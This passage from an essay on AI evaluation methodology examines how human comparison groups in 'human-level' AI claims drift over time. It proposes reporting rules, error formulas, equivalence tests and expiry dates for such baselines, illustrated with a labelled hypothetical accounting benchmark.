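Later users of the levels have changed the comparison group, perhaps without noticing. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines AGI as roughly median human level on most cognitive tasks and equates this with "Competent AGI", which Morris and colleagues define by the median of skilled adults. A model that scored 20% on Mercor's tasks would probably do better than the median adult, who has never closed a company's books, but worse than the average accountant.

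*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten areas, each worth 10% of a total score. Its summary table gives GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57% but includes no score for people. Many of the requirements are fixed pass marks. For instance, a model can earn credit for chemistry by scoring 5, the top mark, on the Advanced Placement exam, which American students take at the end of secondary school.

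This makes the definition closer to an absolute standard than its wording suggests, and protects it from most changes in people. If next year's graduates know less chemistry, a 5 still requires the same knowledge. But the College Board can change how many points earn a 5, as it has for several AP subjects in recent years, and the definition doesn't fix the year of the exam. Some of the definition's other questions age quickly, such as whether most people in the country have heard a particular piece of music.

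The pass marks are also higher than "well-educated adult" implies. A 5 often puts a student at about the 80th percentile of test-takers, and full credit for science requires proficiency in two of three subjects. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered all the areas. An ordinary graduate would score lower, so GPT-5's 57% doesn't mean that it had 57% of an ordinary graduate's abilities.

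Burnell and colleagues, in Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, are the most specific about whom to test. Their baseline is a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, but they don't say when to test these adults or how often to repeat the test. The education requirement could itself make the baseline drift. If the share of a country's adults who finish school rose from 60% to 90%, the sample would include people it used to leave out, and its average might fall even though no individual had become less able.

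| Definition | People | When tested | Tools people may use | Effect if people get worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Adults with the relevant skill | Not stated | Left open | The same model's percentile rises |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A "well-educated adult", mostly through pass marks | Not stated | No general rule for people; AI gets search on some tasks only | Little, unless the pass marks change |
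| Burnell and colleagues | Representative adults with upper secondary education | Not stated | The same as the AI | The same model's percentile rises |

Morris and colleagues also discuss OpenAI's definition, which refers to systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. That target can change even if human performance stays the same. If AI makes bookkeeping almost free, for example, it may no longer make up much of the economically valuable work.

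### A rule for reporting

An evaluator could guard against these problems by reporting six things with every human-level claim. Some of them are long-established in testing, and others are inferences from the evidence on drift:

| What to report | Basis |
|---|---|
| Who the people were, when they took the test, and which tools they and the AI had | Established for people and dates; naming AI tools is an extension |
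| One comparison with a fixed group and one with a current group | Inference from bone scans, growth charts and the drift in judges' standards |
| Whether secure anchor items link the groups | Established |
| An expiry date, and events that require an earlier retest | Age limits for norms are established; the formula and the list of events below are inferences |
| Results for each skill as well as overall | Established in IQ testing |
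| A margin that includes uncertainty about the people | Established in statistics |

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by three American professional bodies, cover several of these points. Under the *Standards*, test publishers should describe the norm sample and the dates of testing, and they are responsible for renorming often enough to keep scores accurate. Wei and colleagues already offer AI evaluators a checklist for human baselines, and the items on dates and expiry could be added to it. Evaluators should choose the comparison group before they see the model's score, because afterwards they may be tempted to pick the group that makes the result more newsworthy.

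An evaluator can keep anchor items off every AI company's servers, because the AI never has to answer them. In the example with forms A and B, people from both years answered the anchor items and the AI did not, but the evaluator could still work out the AI's lead over the group from the earlier year. This method assumes that people's performance has changed by as much on the test as on the anchor items.

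The margin needs more care. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) proposes a test for superintelligence in which an AI has to beat teams of human experts in every family of tasks:

m = (AI average − human average) / (s/√n)

Here n is the number of tasks in the family and s is the SD of the AI's lead from one task to another. The AI passes if m is at least 2 or so, which would be unlikely if its true lead were zero. This allows for the luck of which tasks are on the test. But if the same few people do every task and happen to be weak, the AI's lead will be too large on all the tasks, and s won't reveal it. A better estimate of the lead's standard error adds a term for people:

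standard error = √(s²/n + v²/k)

where k is the number of people and v is the SD of their average scores. Suppose a model leads by 8 points on 100 tasks, with an s of 20. The first formula gives m = 4, a clear pass. If the baseline came from nine people with an SD of 15, the standard error is 5.4 points instead of 2, and m falls to 1.5. Burnell and colleagues list three main sources of uncertainty (the quality of the tasks, what they really measure, and randomness in the AI's answers), and the human sample isn't among them.

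Claims that a model equals people need an equivalence test. A small study often finds no significant difference simply because it's small. Drug researchers therefore decide in advance how large a difference would matter, and call two treatments equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for the difference is within that limit. An evaluator could likewise set a limit of 5 points either way. An interval from −3 to 4 would then support a claim of parity, while one from −10 to 12 would be inconclusive.

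The size of the lead can also help set the expiry date:

years until expiry = smallest plausible lead / fastest plausible yearly improvement in people

Claude Opus 5's lead over accountants like Mercor's was at least about 30 points. If unaided accountants improved by no more than 3 points a year, the claim that the model outperforms them would hold for ten years, about the age at which test reviewers stop rating norms as excellent. At that rate, if the lead might be as small as 1 point, the claim would expire in four months. The formula applies only to claims about current accountants, because a correct claim about the accountants of 2026 stays correct. People who may use the latest AI could improve so fast that a claim about them should expire when the next major model comes out. For a claim that a model is worse than people, the calculation should instead use how fast people might decline.

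Nobody knows these rates well, so some events should trigger a retest whatever the date. These include a leaked anchor item, a new licensing exam or training syllabus, an AI tool spreading through the profession, and a change of judge. The test should also get new tasks when a model reaches its ceiling.

Reporting a separate result for each skill keeps a high average from hiding a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend such a profile because a system could score 90% overall and still be unable to store new memories. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, by which he means as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer. But he thinks it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

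If a model must pass on every skill, though, an error in any one test can make it fail. Suppose a model is truly above the median in all ten of Burnell and colleagues' areas, but each test has a one-in-five chance of missing this. If the errors are independent, the model has only an 11% chance of passing all ten (0.8¹⁰). Drift in the norms for just one area could also change the verdict. Evaluators should therefore publish each skill's result with its own margin, as well as whether the model passed them all.

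### A complete claim

Suppose the people who took forms A and B were accountants, 100 in each year, and that form B had 40 tasks covering three skills of equal weight. With invented details, a full claim might read:

> In March 2027, the model scored 62% on a 40-task test of month-end bookkeeping, working alone with the company's files and a spreadsheet but no internet access. In February 2027, 100 licensed US accountants with three to eight years' experience averaged 58% with the same files and software and no AI, 4 points below the model (95% confidence interval 1 to 7). We estimate from secure anchor items that accountants recruited in the same way in 2024 would have averaged 64%. The model is 2 points behind them (−5.5 to 1.5), which is too close to say which is better. The model scored higher than the 2027 group on finding figures (80% vs. 66%) and calculation (70% vs. 62%), but lower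 on handling unusual entries (36% vs. 46%). These intervals apply only to this set of tasks, and the lead over the 2027 group on similar tasks in general could be from −3 to 11 points. We did not test accountants who had AI. The comparison with current accountants expires in July 2027, or earlier if an anchor item leaks or the licensing exam changes.

The wider interval assumes that the model's lead varies between tasks with an SD of 20 points. A headline could be much shorter, such as "AI beats 2027 accountants working without AI on a bookkeeping test, but not clearly those of 2024". That is still more informative than "AI reaches human level in accounting", which a reader could take to mean that the model handles unusual entries as well as an accountant does.

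A real claim from 2026 gives less information. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that the model beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels, in effect reaching human parity. The statement omits who the people were, when they took the test and what tools they had. Readers have to look up most of these details in ARC Prize's publications.

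Those details suggest that "parity" is too modest a word in one respect. The baseline is the median person who completed each level, but in the data that ARC Prize released, people succeeded in only 42% of their attempts at an environment. If about the same share completed a typical level, the median finisher did better than about 79% of all attempts (the 58% that failed and half of those that succeeded). A model that beats this baseline is well ahead of the typical participant, at least on puzzles of this kind.

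### What would it cost, and who would take part?

Testing people is expensive. If 100 accountants each worked for six hours at $100 an hour, the baseline would cost $60,000 in pay alone. Most academic groups could not afford to repeat it every year for dozens of professions.

Not every claim needs that precision. Twelve accountants, who would cost about $7,200 at the same rate, were enough to show that Claude Opus 5 was far ahead of the average accountant. An evaluator can start with a small group and recruit more people only if the result is close. One baseline can also serve every model tested before it expires, so companies could share the cost. If anchor items make up a quarter of the test, retesting people on those alone would cost about a quarter as much and show whether a full retest was needed.

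The shortage of experts who will work without AI is harder to overcome with money, especially once few of them have trained without it. The CDC could leave the heavier children of 1988 to 1994 out of its growth charts only because earlier surveys had weighed children in the 1960s and 1970s. No later survey could have replaced those measurements. Evaluators should likewise test unaided experts now, starting with the professions where AI is spreading fastest, and keep the experts' work along with their scores.

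If it's too late to collect a baseline from people working without AI, evaluators can use people with an older, named AI tool as the comparison group, as long as the evaluators state that no unaided comparison exists.

### Have frontier tasks outgrown human baselines?

Barton's more fundamental objection is that one person couldn't complete some benchmark tasks without about as much time and help as it took to build them. Benchmark writers keep making tasks harder so that the best models will fail, and some tasks now take many experts tens of hours to build. He compares AI to cars, which are useful because they go much faster than people can run. By that reasoning, benchmarks should measure work that used to be impossible or far too expensive, and a baseline from one person would tell us little about it.

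The effort needed to build a task is weak evidence that one person can't solve it. Writers have to invent a company's files, hide realistic traps in them, agree on an answer key and check it, and none of this is part of solving the task. Barton gives the accounting tasks as an example, yet the best accountant scored about 90% on the simplified versions, and most attempts took no more than three hours. The full versions may be beyond one person, but some people would have to try them to show this.

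Some tasks are probably too large for one person, and for those tasks the natural comparison is a team. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* compares AI with groups of experts under the same constraints, including limits on cost. Five experts working 20 hours each at $100 an hour would cost $10,000 per attempt, so an evaluator could afford this for only a few tasks. A human-level claim should state the size of the team and the hours it worked, because ten experts might succeed where five failed.

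If even teams of people can't do a task, a human baseline provides no information beyond that fact. When everybody scores close to zero, evaluators can't tell whether people have improved or declined, just as they can't tell how good a model is once it scores 100%. An absolute standard works better for these tasks. For example, a computer can check a proof or time a program without any data on human performance.

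But ordinary work will still need human baselines, even as models progress on such tasks. Employers will still have to decide whether to give bookkeeping or chart design to a person or a model, and benchmarks made up only of tasks beyond human ability wouldn't help them. The models that lead on the hardest benchmarks still fell short of Epoch's standard for its staff.

### Should evaluators stop saying "human-level"?

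There is a good case for dropping the phrase "human-level". It doesn't identify the people, the date or the tools, and a model can be far above people on one skill and below them on another. "Scored higher than the average US accountant working without AI in 2026" is longer but much harder to misunderstand. An engineer who wants to know whether a model can do a job may not need to compare it with people.

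The comparison with humans is harder to give up. Burnell and colleagues argue that human abilities are a key reference point for general AI, because a system that had all of them would be a historic milestone and have countless uses. People are also the practical alternative to AI in most workplaces. A hospital told that a system finds 25% of growths can't tell whether to buy it without knowing what share its own doctors find.

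Other fields still use units that began as comparisons with a group that no longer matters to the measurement. James Watt defined horsepower in the 1780s to help sell steam engines to people who used horses. The unit still works because its value is fixed and doesn't depend on the strength of today's horses. A score relative to the accountants of 2026 could become a similar unit for measuring AI over decades, as long as readers don't mistake it for a comparison with accountants working at the time of each test.

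The term "human-level" does the most harm in laws, contracts and safety policies, where people may act on it years after someone wrote it. A contract that takes effect when an AI "reaches human level" is likely to cause a dispute about which humans it means. The parties could avoid this by naming a test, a passing score and a human comparison group with a stated date, and by agreeing on who will decide whether that group is still a fair comparison.
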